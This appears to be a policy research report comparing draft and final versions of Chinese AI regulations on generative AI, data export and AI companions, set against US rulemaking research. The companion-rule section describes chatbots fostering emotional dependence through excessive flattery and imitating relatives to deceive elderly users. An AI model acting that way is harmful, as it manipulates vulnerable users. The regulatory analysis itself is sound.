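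Public comments are the easiest influence to study, at least in the United States, where agencies publish them. In *When Will They Listen?*, a study for the Mercatus Center, Stuart Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. *Comments that Count* (2026) examined corporate governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Letters from listed companies were more likely than others to precede material changes in the direction the writer wanted, particularly when the letters took management's side.

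Whether a provision is dropped or softened may also depend more on procedure than on anyone's preference. When commenters push back hard, the SEC often finds it easier to drop a provision than to soften it, because rewriting a proposal can be legally risky and slow, according to *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A duty that was removed therefore didn't necessarily face stronger opponents than one that was weakened.

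Public comments do not explain most changes. In the EPA rules that Fan and Yao studied, agency staff revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 52 percent of the rest. Within any single rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 percent of the duties, and most revisions were to duties that no commenter had mentioned. The absence of a public request from a company therefore does not show that another agency asked for a change. The drafter may have had second thoughts, feared a lawsuit, or met a company in private.

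Central review also makes it harder to tell who weakened a provision. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied lobbying of the White House office that reviews draft rules, and suggest that the obscurity of the review may give a president a rare opportunity to help interest groups. A change made during review could have started with a company, a department, the President's own staff, or more than one of them. If a company persuades an industry ministry to insist on a carve-out, both have helped weaken the provision.

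It is easier to tell who changed a provision when each amendment carries its proposer's name, as in the European Parliament. *David and Goliath* (2019) compares amendments to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by party, using a civil society group's data. Left-wing and Green members mostly proposed amendments that strengthened privacy, while the other parties mostly proposed ones that weakened it. But the member who proposed an amendment may not be the person who thought of it.

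### Comparisons that narrow the field

It is useful to compare joint rules with rules that the same regulator drafted and finalised alone. If its solo rules keep 70 percent of their duties at full strength and its joint rules keep 50 percent, the co-authors may explain the gap. The subject matter may also explain it, because a regulator is more likely to share contested subjects and handle simple ones alone. The best comparison is between rules on similar subjects from the same months, when the economy and the political mood were roughly the same.

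Agencies may also choose which rules to join, and that can make them look more influential than they are. For example, a ministry might sign a rule because the draft already favored its position. Research on public pressure campaigns faces a similar problem. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that these campaigns directly made lobbying more successful. One possible reason is that groups decide whether to campaign based on their existing chances of winning.

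Several rules with the same signatories are better evidence of who weakened a provision than one rule is. If duties on manufacturers get weaker in five rules that an industry ministry signed, coincidence becomes less plausible. The most informative comparison is between two similar rules whose signatories differ by one agency. Comparing duties within a rule also helps, because an economic slump should lead to weaker expensive duties generally, whereas a ministry protecting its own clients should weaken mainly the duties that fall on them.

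Shared wording can also help identify who prompted a change. Spangher and colleagues used a model to check 1,000 pairings of a public comment with a changed or new provision. In 14 percent, the final text adopted phrasing from the comment that the proposal had lacked. In one aviation rule, a commenter remarked that a restricted area would be active for fewer than 36 days a year, and the final text capped it at 36. The same search can work with a ministry's earlier policy papers. A match isn't proof, because the commenter or the ministry may have taken the phrase from the drafter.

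The best evidence is a draft from the middle of the process. If a duty was intact in the version sent to the other ministries and weaker in the version that came back, that narrows the search to the weeks of that review and the people who read the draft then. In the United States, the disclosure rules for White House review sometimes make both versions available. Elsewhere it usually takes a leak, and leakers choose which drafts to release. Without a document that names whoever asked for the change, one can usually say only that it suited a particular co-author.

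### Concessions before the first public draft

None of these comparisons can reveal a duty that the lead drafter gave up before publishing anything, unless an earlier draft leaks. Researchers on US rulemaking, including Wagner, Barnes and Peters in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, treat the period before publication as a separate stage. Organised interests are also active during it, according to research reviewed in Holm and Goodwin's *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025).

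In the invented example, suppose the regulator's first internal draft had twelve duties, and an industry ministry persuaded it to drop two before publication. Five of the twelve, or 42 percent, then survived at full strength or better, but comparing the public texts still gives 50 percent. The error can also run the other way, if another agency persuaded the regulator to add a duty before publication.

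A high survival rate is therefore ambiguous. In Leahey's data, 57 percent of proposed duties survived at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department. Leahey suggests that one possible reason for such differences is that some agencies do more of their revising before they publish. In the *Conclusion* to the same work, Judge-Lord found that among proposed rules that already dealt with environmental justice, those that drew more comments were less likely to change, which is consistent with the agency having anticipated the scrutiny. If a Chinese draft reaches its final form almost unchanged, the other ministries may have had no objections, or they may have already secured the changes they wanted.

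## What did China's generative AI rule lose and gain when seven agencies signed it?

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China alone published a draft rule on generative AI. It issued the final version with the National Development and Reform Commission and five other agencies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) dates the joint issue to 10 July. The final rule, usually called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August and was China's first binding rule specifically on generative AI.

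The two texts are an unusually good pair to compare because only three months and one public consultation separate them. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) gives the draft in Chinese and English. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English version of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the State Council's gazette has the official Chinese text. The Chinese wording settles several points that translations and commentaries get wrong.

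| Harm or aim | CAC draft, April 2023 | Seven-agency rule, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harms below | Covers developing and using generative AI to serve the public (Art. 2) | Exempts research and internal use that does not serve the public (Art. 2) | Narrowed or clarified |
| Forbidden political and social content | Output must not contain it (Art. 4) | Services must not generate it; the list changes slightly and users are bound too (Art. 4) | Kept, partly tightened |
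| False output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy (Art. 4) | Weakened |
| False or skewed training data | Ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) | Weakened |
| Discrimination by the system | Measures to prevent it in design, training and service (Art. 4) | Effective measures to prevent it (Art. 4) | Kept |
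| Discrimination against a user | No discriminatory output based on the user's race, nationality, sex and so on (Art. 12) | Absent | Removed |
| Content security | Security assessment and algorithm filing before any public launch (Art. 6) | Only for services able to sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) | Weakened |
| Content security | Filter output that breaks the rule and prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove illegal output, correct the model and report; no deadline (Art. 14) | Mixed |
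| Misuse by users | Cut off users who break the law or business or social ethics (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law; keep records and report (Art. 14) | Mixed |
| Tracing users | Require real identities (Art. 9) | Absent | Removed |
| Privacy | No profiling of users from their inputs and usage (Art. 11) | Absent | Removed |
| Dependence | Measures against overreliance or addiction by any user (Art. 10) | Measures for minors only (Art. 10) | Weakened |
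| Official oversight | Give regulators information on data and algorithms on request (Art. 17) | Cooperate with inspections, explain data and algorithms, give technical and data support (Art. 19) | Mostly tightened |
| Deception | Label generated images and video (Art. 16) | Same (Art. 12) | Same |
| All the harms above | Correction orders, suspension or termination, and fines where no other law sets a penalty (Art. 20) | Correction orders and suspension, without fines (Art. 21) | Weakened |
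| Content security | Absent | The CAC has non-compliant foreign services dealt with by technical means (Art. 20) | Added |
| Privacy | Absent | No collection of unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) | Added |
| Industrial growth | State support for basic AI technology (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security; support for applications, computing power and public data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) | Expanded |

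Of the 15 draft safety provisions in the table, three disappeared, six became weaker or narrower, two changed in both directions, and four kept their force or gained some. A different way of splitting the articles would change those numbers, and the table leaves out the articles on intellectual property, complaints and the annotation of training data. (The last two became slightly more demanding.)

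### Forbidden content

The ban on political content remained a duty of result, so companies still can't defend a forbidden answer by showing that they tried to prevent it. The draft barred output containing material such as content that subverted state power, incited separatism or promoted terrorism. The final rule still forbids providers to generate such material, and it adds content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also drops one very vague category, content that might disrupt economic or social order, and ties the whole list to what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. These last two changes gave companies some legal certainty.

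Article 4 later requires only "effective measures" to make output more accurate. The drafters changed a duty of result into a duty of conduct for accuracy, but not for political content.

The final rule dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model and the explicit aim of preventing a repeat. Retraining a large model is expensive and can't guarantee that a particular kind of answer will never come back. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) lists the retraining requirement itself among the things dropped, but Article 14 still requires providers to correct the model through measures such as retraining. The final rule also requires providers to promptly stop and remove illegal output and report it to the authorities, which the draft did not. This new duty applies only to illegal content, whereas the draft covered any output that broke the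 rule, including output that was merely false. The final version may well be stricter than the draft on political speech.

The loss is clearer for security assessments. The draft required every provider to submit an assessment to the CAC and register its algorithms before offering a generative AI product to the public. The final rule limits both duties to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that can sway opinion or help people organise. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, published the day the rule came out, Jia and Wang (2023) note that the final article also omits the word "before". In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng present the assessment requirement as balancing the lighter penalties, but the draft already contained a broader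 one.

This was arguably a correction. The draft borrowed its assessment procedure from a 2018 rule written for services that can sway public opinion, and the final text returned to that rule's scope. Whether a service needs an assessment now depends on its political influence, so a service with little effect on public opinion is exempt even if it gives dangerous advice.

The inspection powers also grew. Article 19 of the final rule requires companies to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work, and to provide "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng overstate the change when they say that companies must hand over their actual training data and algorithms. The article is vaguer than that, though an inspector could certainly read it as a right to see the data. It also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets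 and personal information confidential, a protection for companies that the draft lacked.

Article 20, on foreign services, is new. If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC must tell the relevant bodies to take technical and other measures, which in practice means blocking access. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but Sun and Zeng note that sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered logins shortly after its release. The Cybersecurity Law already contained a similar power, so the article mostly confirms that this power extends to AI.

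### Accuracy, privacy and dependence

Most of the provisions that were clearly weakened concern harms other than forbidden speech. The draft required companies to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. A large language model learns from billions of passages, many from the internet, and no company could check them all. The Carnegie Endowment paper on China's AI policy cycles calls the standard "effectively impossible". The final rule requires only that companies take effective measures to improve the data. It doesn't specify how much effort is enough, though technical standards later supplied some of the detail.

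This is dilution as defined earlier, but it is less clear that users lost much protection. When every company breaks a duty, it mainly lets the regulator choose whom to punish. Requiring companies to take effective steps could protect users better if somebody enforces the requirement.

The provisions on discrimination changed in a similar way. The list of protected groups in Article 4 is nearly the same length in the draft and the final rule. Jia and Wang describe the final list as an expansion because they compare it with the draft's Article 12, which named only race, nationality and sex. The final Chinese text of Article 4 adds health and no longer names race (*zhongzu*) separately from ethnicity (*minzu*), although AGORA's English version still has both words. These changes probably matter little, since the list is open-ended. Losing Article 12 matters more, because it flatly banned discriminatory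 output, while the surviving clause only requires effective measures.

The final rule removed some privacy protections and added others. The largest cut was the draft's ban on using people's inputs and usage to build profiles of them. That ban was a substantial safeguard because a chatbot provider can learn about a user's health, debts or politics from ordinary conversation, although the Personal Information Protection Law still applies. The final rule adds a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information and gives people rights to see and copy their data, while the draft gave them rights only to correction, deletion and masking.

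The final rule also dropped the real-name requirement. Jia and Wang treat this as a major gain for privacy and infer that people can use the services anonymously. Davis Wright Tremaine cautions that the Cybersecurity Law may still require providers to verify identities. That reading seems safer, since the draft article was based on the Cybersecurity Law. Either way, the CAC lost a clause that would have helped it trace users, so not every deletion hurt the public.

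Commentators have paid less attention to the change on dependence. The draft required providers to prevent users from relying too heavily on generated content or becoming addicted to it. The final rule limits this duty to minors. It requires "effective" measures where the draft required "appropriate" ones, so the duty to children is at least as strong as before. This fits the earlier expectation that child protection survives because no signatory opposes it.

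The draft also required providers to cut off users for misuse such as spam, malicious posting and writing malware. The final rule replaces these examples with illegal activity in general. Providers can now start with a warning, but they must keep records and report the user to the authorities. The rule still covers someone who writes malware for a crime, but not someone who posts legal advertisements that annoy people.

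Neither the April draft nor the final rule requires testing models for help with biological weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks or a tendency to escape human control. The seven agencies therefore can't have bargained such a requirement away after April, and we can't tell from this case how they would have treated one.

Dropping the draft's fines weakened the final rule less than it might seem. Where no other law set a penalty, the draft allowed regulators to fine a provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000 at the time), which a large technology company would hardly have noticed. The final rule still allows regulators to suspend a service, which would cost such a company far more, but not to terminate it permanently. Both versions also direct regulators to first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

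### The research exemption and the promotional articles

The rule's widest exemption is for research and internal use. It covers companies, universities, research institutes, cultural bodies and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* notes that this exempts uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation when the public has no access to them. The potential harms from these uses are injuries and accidents, which have little to do with political speech.

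How much the final text narrowed the rule's scope depends on how one reads a sentence in the Chinese draft. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft applied to research, development and use, as well as to public services. But the Chinese can equally be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI products in order to serve the public, in which case the draft never covered a laboratory that released nothing. Lawyers and companies could not be sure which reading was right, and the final text resolved the doubt in their favour. Once a company offers a public chatbot, the final rule still regulates how it trained the model.

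The promotional clauses are also only partly new. The draft's Article 3 already supported home-grown innovation in algorithms and frameworks, wider use of them and international cooperation. The final rule's Article 6 expands that into support for chips, shared computing power and public collections of training data. Its Article 5 encourages AI applications in every industry, and its Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that varies by type and level of service. None of these articles cancels a safety duty, but they could matter a great deal to an official deciding whether a company's measures were effective enough.

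### Who softened the rule?

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang gives the account closest to the veto-player argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang writes that the final text "appears to be" a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC and other authorities, and that the side favouring AI development had gained the upper hand. Zhang names the science ministry, the industry ministry and the NDRC as counterweights to the CAC, and reads the final rule's citation of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis as a sign of the science ministry's role. This account is reasonable, but Zhang cites no record of the talks and infers them from what the agencies usually want and what the final text contains.

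Others stress the public consultation. Sun and Zeng think several changes came from feedback by legal experts and by companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. MERICS also credits public comments and industry concerns, and counts the rule among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, scholars held roundtables and published proposals for specific changes, while Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had a product at stake, since it had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft came out.

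Two of the largest changes roughly matched what people outside the ministries had asked for. MERICS reports that Chinese AI experts had called for major revisions to the clauses on true and accurate training data. *平衡与发展* (2023), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, says that the exemption for research and internal use incorporated public comments. No comparable document shows the NDRC or the industry ministry asking for either change.

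The two explanations are hard to separate, though. Sun and Zeng's list of commenters includes research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. When such an institute publishes a criticism, it may be giving its own expert view or making the ministry's case in public. The accounts by Zhang and by Sun and Zeng also aren't fully independent, since Jingxian Zeng worked as a research assistant on Zhang's article.

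The Carnegie Endowment paper puts more weight on the economy and the shock of ChatGPT. China's growth had fallen to about 3 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. In this account, the leadership became willing to give up some control for growth and gave the NDRC a larger role for the same reason. If so, the NDRC's signature was partly a result of the same change that softened the rule.

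Chinese experts also offered the CAC a way to loosen the rule without appearing to give up on security. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI law scholar, argued in the title of an analysis of the final text that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. On that view, even a security agency has a reason to remove a duty that slows Chinese companies.

### The order of events

On 28 April 2023, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, discussed AI. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that the published summary was the first from the Politburo to promote general AI. The summary also called for attention to risks. Pan's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* reports that Xi discussed AI again less than two weeks later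 and linked it to a modern industrial system.

Public comments closed on 10 May. The CAC's leadership approved a text on 23 May, only 13 days later. The joint order is dated 10 July, 48 days after that, and the CAC published the rule on 13 July.

According to the order printed in the State Council's gazette, the CAC approved the rule at a meeting on 23 May and the other six bodies "agreed" to it, but the order gives no date for their agreement. The six may have negotiated while the CAC was reading comments, reopened the text after the CAC's meeting, or accepted it as it stood. The May text would show which changes came before the meeting, but it is not public.

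The Politburo's statement came early enough to influence the CAC's own thinking before it approved anything. An official question-and-answer document on the final rule lists implementing the instructions of Xi and the Party leadership as the first reason for the rule, and quotes the line on general AI. But it doesn't explain why any clause changed between April and July, and official documents routinely credit the leadership, so the quotation is weak evidence of cause. Still, the timing makes it possible that the CAC softened its draft because of a signal from the leadership, without any ministry forcing it to.

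The signals after 23 May were mixed. On 30 May Xi chaired a meeting that warned of AI's risks and called for stronger national security measures, according to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). Shortly before the rule came out, the CAC wanted companies to obtain a licence before releasing a generative model, according to a Financial Times story summarised in China Economic Review's *China drawing up tighter AI rules*. The final text has no requirement called a licence.

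If the report was right, the CAC may have been pushing for stricter control as late as July and lost. But the newspaper's sources may have been describing the security assessment, which Zhang also treats as a form of licensing. The summary contrasts the licence with a draft that let companies register within ten working days after launch, but omits the draft's requirement of an assessment before launch. This omission makes it doubtful that the CAC's position had hardened as much as the story suggests.

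### Traces of the other agencies in the text

The changes in who administers the rule are easier to connect to the co-authors. The draft named the CAC or its local offices in five articles, under which they would receive security assessments, set further requirements for training data, request information, take reports from users and impose penalties. The final rule mostly refers to "relevant departments" instead. It names the CAC as the body that acts against foreign services, and Article 16 lists internet regulators among eight kinds of department that are to manage generative AI within their own fields.

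Co-authorship explains the change from the CAC to "relevant departments" as the recipient of reports better than company lobbying does. Baidu had little reason to care which of them received a report, but other ministries had strong reasons to. Article 16 even mentions press and publication, whose regulator did not sign. A joint rule more or less has to share powers out in this way, so the wording doesn't prove that the agencies fought hard over it.

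The promotional articles are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Economic ministries handle computing power, chips and public data platforms, and an internet regulator responding to complaints about its draft could have softened the duties without adding an industrial programme. But companies would also have welcomed the programme.

The rule's carve-outs match the interests of some of the agencies that signed it, but not all. The exemption for research suits the science and education ministries. Under Article 2, other state provisions on news, film and television also take precedence over the rule, which suits the broadcasting regulator. The police ministry signed too, but the rule has no exemption for policing. The ministry may not have needed one, since software that police use internally doesn't serve the public.

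The other agencies probably influenced who enforces the rule and how supportive its language is toward industry. They may plausibly have helped weaken the safety duties too, but public criticism and the leadership's interest in growth could have produced most of the same cuts. One way to test this is to see whether the CAC has loosened rules when acting alone.

### The data-export rules as a control

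Less than a year after the generative AI rule, the CAC loosened its rules on sending data abroad. The rules it had introduced in 2022 and 2023 required many companies to pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate before transferring personal information or "important data" out of China. The CAC published a draft removing many of these requirements on 28 September 2023 and issued the final version on 22 March 2024. These rules address the exposure of data rather than harm caused by what an AI system does.

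Only Zhuang Rongwen, director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, signed the agency's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024). The order issuing them mentions no agreement by other bodies, unlike the order for the generative AI rule.

The relaxation was large. According to *数据跨境流动新规正式生效* (2024), by lawyers at Han Kun, an ordinary company now needs a security assessment only if it exports important data, the personal information of more than a million people since the start of the year, or the sensitive personal information of more than 10,000. Below those levels, a contract or certificate is enough for any sensitive information and for ordinary personal information on more than 100,000 people. Many routine transfers, such as trade and manufacturing data without personal information or important data, need no assessment, contract or certificate.

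Most of this was already in the CAC's draft, as JD Supra notes. The final version extended some exemptions but set clearer limits for sensitive information. It also changed the title from "Regulating and Promoting" to "Promoting and Regulating". WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024) interprets this change as at least a nominal shift towards easier data flows, in line with the State Council's liberalising programmes. The generative AI rule, which seven agencies signed, changed emphasis in a similar way in the same year, but this rule did so with only one signature.

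Economic pressure is the obvious factor common to the AI rule and the data-export rules. CMS's *China relaxes Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules with New Provisions* links the easing of the data-export rules to the cost of the old ones and to China's efforts to attract foreign investment. Zhang, whose account of the AI rule stresses negotiation between agencies, attributes the data-export draft to complaints from businesses and the need to restore investors' confidence. If those pressures could sway the CAC on data exports in September 2023, they could have swayed it on the AI rule in May.

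The control also makes the 48-day gap in the AI case weaker evidence of an argument between ministries. The CAC approved the data-export rules on 28 November 2023 and then took 115 days to issue them, although it had no co-signers to wait for. Geopolitechs notes that they appeared on the eve of the China Development Forum, where senior officials meet foreign chief executives, and suggests they may have been a welcoming gesture. The AI rule also came out at a convenient time, the day after Premier Li Qiang met internet companies to encourage them. The NDRC had just endorsed some of those companies' technology projects, as Jia and Wang report. A long wait before publication may therefore reflect the political calendar as easily as an argument between ministries.

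The comparison has weaknesses. The data-export rules loosened duties that were already in force and that companies could show were expensive, while the AI draft had never taken effect. The data-export rules also barely involved forbidden speech, the CAC's central concern. And although the CAC signed them alone, it may have acted under pressure from the rest of the government. Most of the relaxations were in the first public draft, so the commerce ministry, the NDRC or the State Council may have secured them before September.

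## Do China's other joint AI rules show the same pattern?

The generative AI rule alone can't show whether having more agencies sign a rule weakens the duties that are expensive for companies. Six other rules help because the mix of agencies varies among them.

The six rules cover recommendation algorithms (which choose what each user sees), "deep synthesis" (the official term for deepfakes and other machine-made media), facial recognition, labels on AI-generated content, AI companions, and ethics review of AI research. The CAC published the drafts of the first five alone, and the industry ministry led the sixth.

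| Rule | Draft | Final text and signatories | Main safety changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC, August 2021 | December 2021: CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator | Protection of elderly users added; top fine raised from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan | Stronger |
| Deep synthesis | CAC, January 2022 | November 2022: CAC, industry ministry, police ministry | The draft's own fines dropped in favour of penalties in other laws | Weaker on penalties |
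| Facial recognition | CAC, August 2023 | March 2025: CAC, police ministry | Research and algorithm training exempted; registration required at 100,000 stored faces instead of 10,000 | Weaker |
| Labelling of AI content | CAC, September 2024 | March 2025: CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | Duties to attach visible and hidden labels kept | Little change |
| AI companions | CAC, December 2025 | April 2026: CAC, NDRC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator | Narrower scope and softer crisis duty; some stricter protection of children; fines added | Mixed |
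| AI ethics review | Industry ministry with other bodies, August 2025 | March 2026: industry ministry and nine other bodies | Duty to set up ethics committees lost a qualifying phrase | Slightly stronger |

### Four rules without the NDRC

The NDRC signed none of the first four rules, yet only the ones on recommendation algorithms and labelling were softened less than the generative AI rule. All four should have been softened less if the NDRC's signature were what softens Chinese AI rules.

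The facial recognition rule fits the veto-player account least well. The police ministry was the only co-signer, and it had no obvious reason to exempt laboratories or to let businesses store ten times as many faces before registering. Companies or a ministry that did not sign may have pressed for both changes. The CAC may also have changed its mind during the 19 months between draft and final text, when the government was trying to revive growth. Because this research exemption appeared without the science ministry's signature, it is harder to explain the similar exemption in the generative AI rule as a concession made to win that ministry's agreement.

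The generative AI rule's narrower security assessment also has a precedent from before the NDRC was involved. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis already limited algorithm filing to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

The orders for the two oldest rules, which are on the State Council's website, also show the time between approval and issue. The CAC approved the recommendation rule 45 days before the four agencies issued it. The gap was 22 days for the deep synthesis rule, issued by three agencies, and 48 days for the generative AI rule, issued by seven. The wait was longer for rules with more signatories, but three rules are a very small sample, and the data-export rules took 115 days with no co-signer.

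### AI companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft rule on "anthropomorphic interactive services", meaning AI products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The best-known examples are virtual girlfriends and boyfriends. The public had until 25 January to comment, and the CAC's notice lists no other drafter. Five agencies issued the final rule on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. One of the five was the market regulator, which handles consumer protection and competition.

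Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains an English translation of the draft, and the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) covers the whole final text. Comparing them gives a more complicated picture than most summaries do.

| Harm or aim | CAC draft, December 2025 | Five-agency rule, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harms below | Covers AI that imitates human traits and interacts emotionally (Art. 2) | Covers only continuous emotional interaction (Art. 2) | Narrowed |
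| Forbidden political content | Short list (Art. 7) | Longer list, including subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism" (Art. 8) | Strengthened |
| Emotional dependence | Companies must not design for it (Art. 9) | Must not make it a goal of the service, and must not induce it by excessive flattery (Arts. 8 and 10) | Strengthened |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; company alerts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | Company takes necessary measures to intervene and alerts the contact (Art. 13) | Weakened |
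| Virtual relatives and partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | Banned (Art. 14) | Strengthened |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent for anyone under 18 (Art. 12) | Guardian's consent only under 14 (Art. 14) | Weakened |
| Content that harms minors | No separate ban | Separate ban (Art. 8) | Added |
| Deception of elderly users | No imitation of their relatives (Art. 13) | Warnings, guidance and help (Art. 15) | Weakened |
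| Privacy | Separate consent before training on any conversation data (Art. 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) | Weakened |
| Overuse | After two hours, a reminder to take a break (Art. 17) | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time (Art. 18) | Weakened |
| Trapping users who want to leave | Stop promptly when asked (Art. 18) | Same (Art. 19) | Same |
| Undetected dangers | Report major safety risks to the authorities (Art. 23) | Act on them and keep records (Art. 24) | Weakened |
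| All the harms above | Safety assessment at launch and again at a million registered or 100,000 monthly users (Art. 21) | Same triggers (Art. 22) | Same |
| All the harms above | Warnings and suspension, without fines (Art. 29) | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) | Strengthened |

Seven of the 14 rows became weaker or narrower, five became stronger or were new, and two stayed the same.

The narrower scope matters most because every duty depends on it. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that nearly any public chatbot could fit the draft's definition, since most sound human and will discuss feelings if a user wants to. The final text adds the word "continuous" and excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided they involve no continuous emotional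 interaction. A homework tutor that a lonely child comes to confide in could therefore still be covered. The rule has no test for when emotional interaction becomes continuous, and many people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one.

The draft's most demanding clause required a human operator to take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The company now has to take "necessary" measures, such as providing help, and largely decides what those are. Singer and Sheehan called the original requirement logistically complicated. They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The change is dilution as defined here, but it may leave some users better off.

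Other parts of the crisis clause grew. A company must now also intervene and alert the guardian or emergency contact when it finds that a user is suffering a serious financial loss. This could help victims of fraud. Every user is supposed to supply details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft required contact details only from minors and the elderly.

### Stricter for children, looser for the elderly

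The ban on virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18 is the clearest gain in the final text. The draft would have allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's consent. The final rule also bans content that might lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour, develop bad habits or experience extreme emotions.

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, also counts the requirement of parental consent under 14 as a gain. It looks more like a loss compared with the draft, which required a guardian's explicit consent before a company offered emotional companionship to any minor. Now 14- to 17-year-olds can use the permitted kinds of companion without a guardian's consent. Parents also lost an explicit right to have a child's old conversations deleted. They can still receive safety alerts, see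 a summary of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending.

According to the newsletter, the draft's single "minor mode" became several modes for different ages. The article can also be read as requiring one mode, with parental controls suited to each age group. Both readings add distinctions by age to the draft, which treated a six-year-old and a 17-year-old alike.

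How well any of this works depends on spotting minors in the first place, and here the wording became a little softer. The draft required companies to have the ability to identify minors and to switch a suspected minor to the protected mode. The final text requires "effective measures" to identify them, and the switch follows once the company has identified a user as a minor. The ban on virtual partners is a duty of result, but it rests on this duty of conduct. A company that has made a reasonable effort and still missed a 15-year-old could argue that it didn't break the rule. (Several platforms have introduced real-name checks since the rule took effect, as 钟 (2026) reports in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*.)

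For elderly users, by contrast, the final rule drops a ban. The draft prohibited companies from imitating an elderly user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. A chatbot that talks like a dead husband or an absent son may comfort someone, but it may also confuse them or make them easy to cheat. The final rule bans virtual relatives for minors instead, and for elderly users it requires companies to give warnings, guidance and prompt answers to requests for help.

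That fits the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan, which promotes AI across the economy and called for faster development of companion apps. Both versions of the rule encourage companionship for the elderly, and the final one adds childcare and support for people with special needs. The draft encouraged companies to expand into new uses "on the premise of fully demonstrating safety and reliability", but the final text drops that condition and asks only that they expand in an orderly way.

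Both texts base special protection mainly on age. Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the final rule for this in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. An isolated adult with depression may be more vulnerable to an AI companion than most 17-year-olds, but gets no special protection until a crisis is visible.

### What companies objected to

The draft alarmed the industry, which complained most often about training data. AI companies use people's conversations with their models to improve those models, and existing Chinese standards let them do this by default as long as users can opt out. The draft required "separate consent", meaning a company would have to ask each user specifically.

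Geopolitechs, whose author is an analyst at a large Chinese technology company, wrote that such data would become almost impossible to obtain. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a similar criticism by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, requested their data as soon as they opened it. Chen also expected companies to object collectively and the CAC to make significant changes, as it had in 2023. Singer and Sheehan called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely".

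The final rule requires separate consent only for conversation data that is sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes health, finances and anything about a child under 14. People tell AI companions a great deal about their health, so companies will still have to separate the sensitive data from the rest or ask for consent for all of it. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, advise companies that their opt-out systems may need to change.

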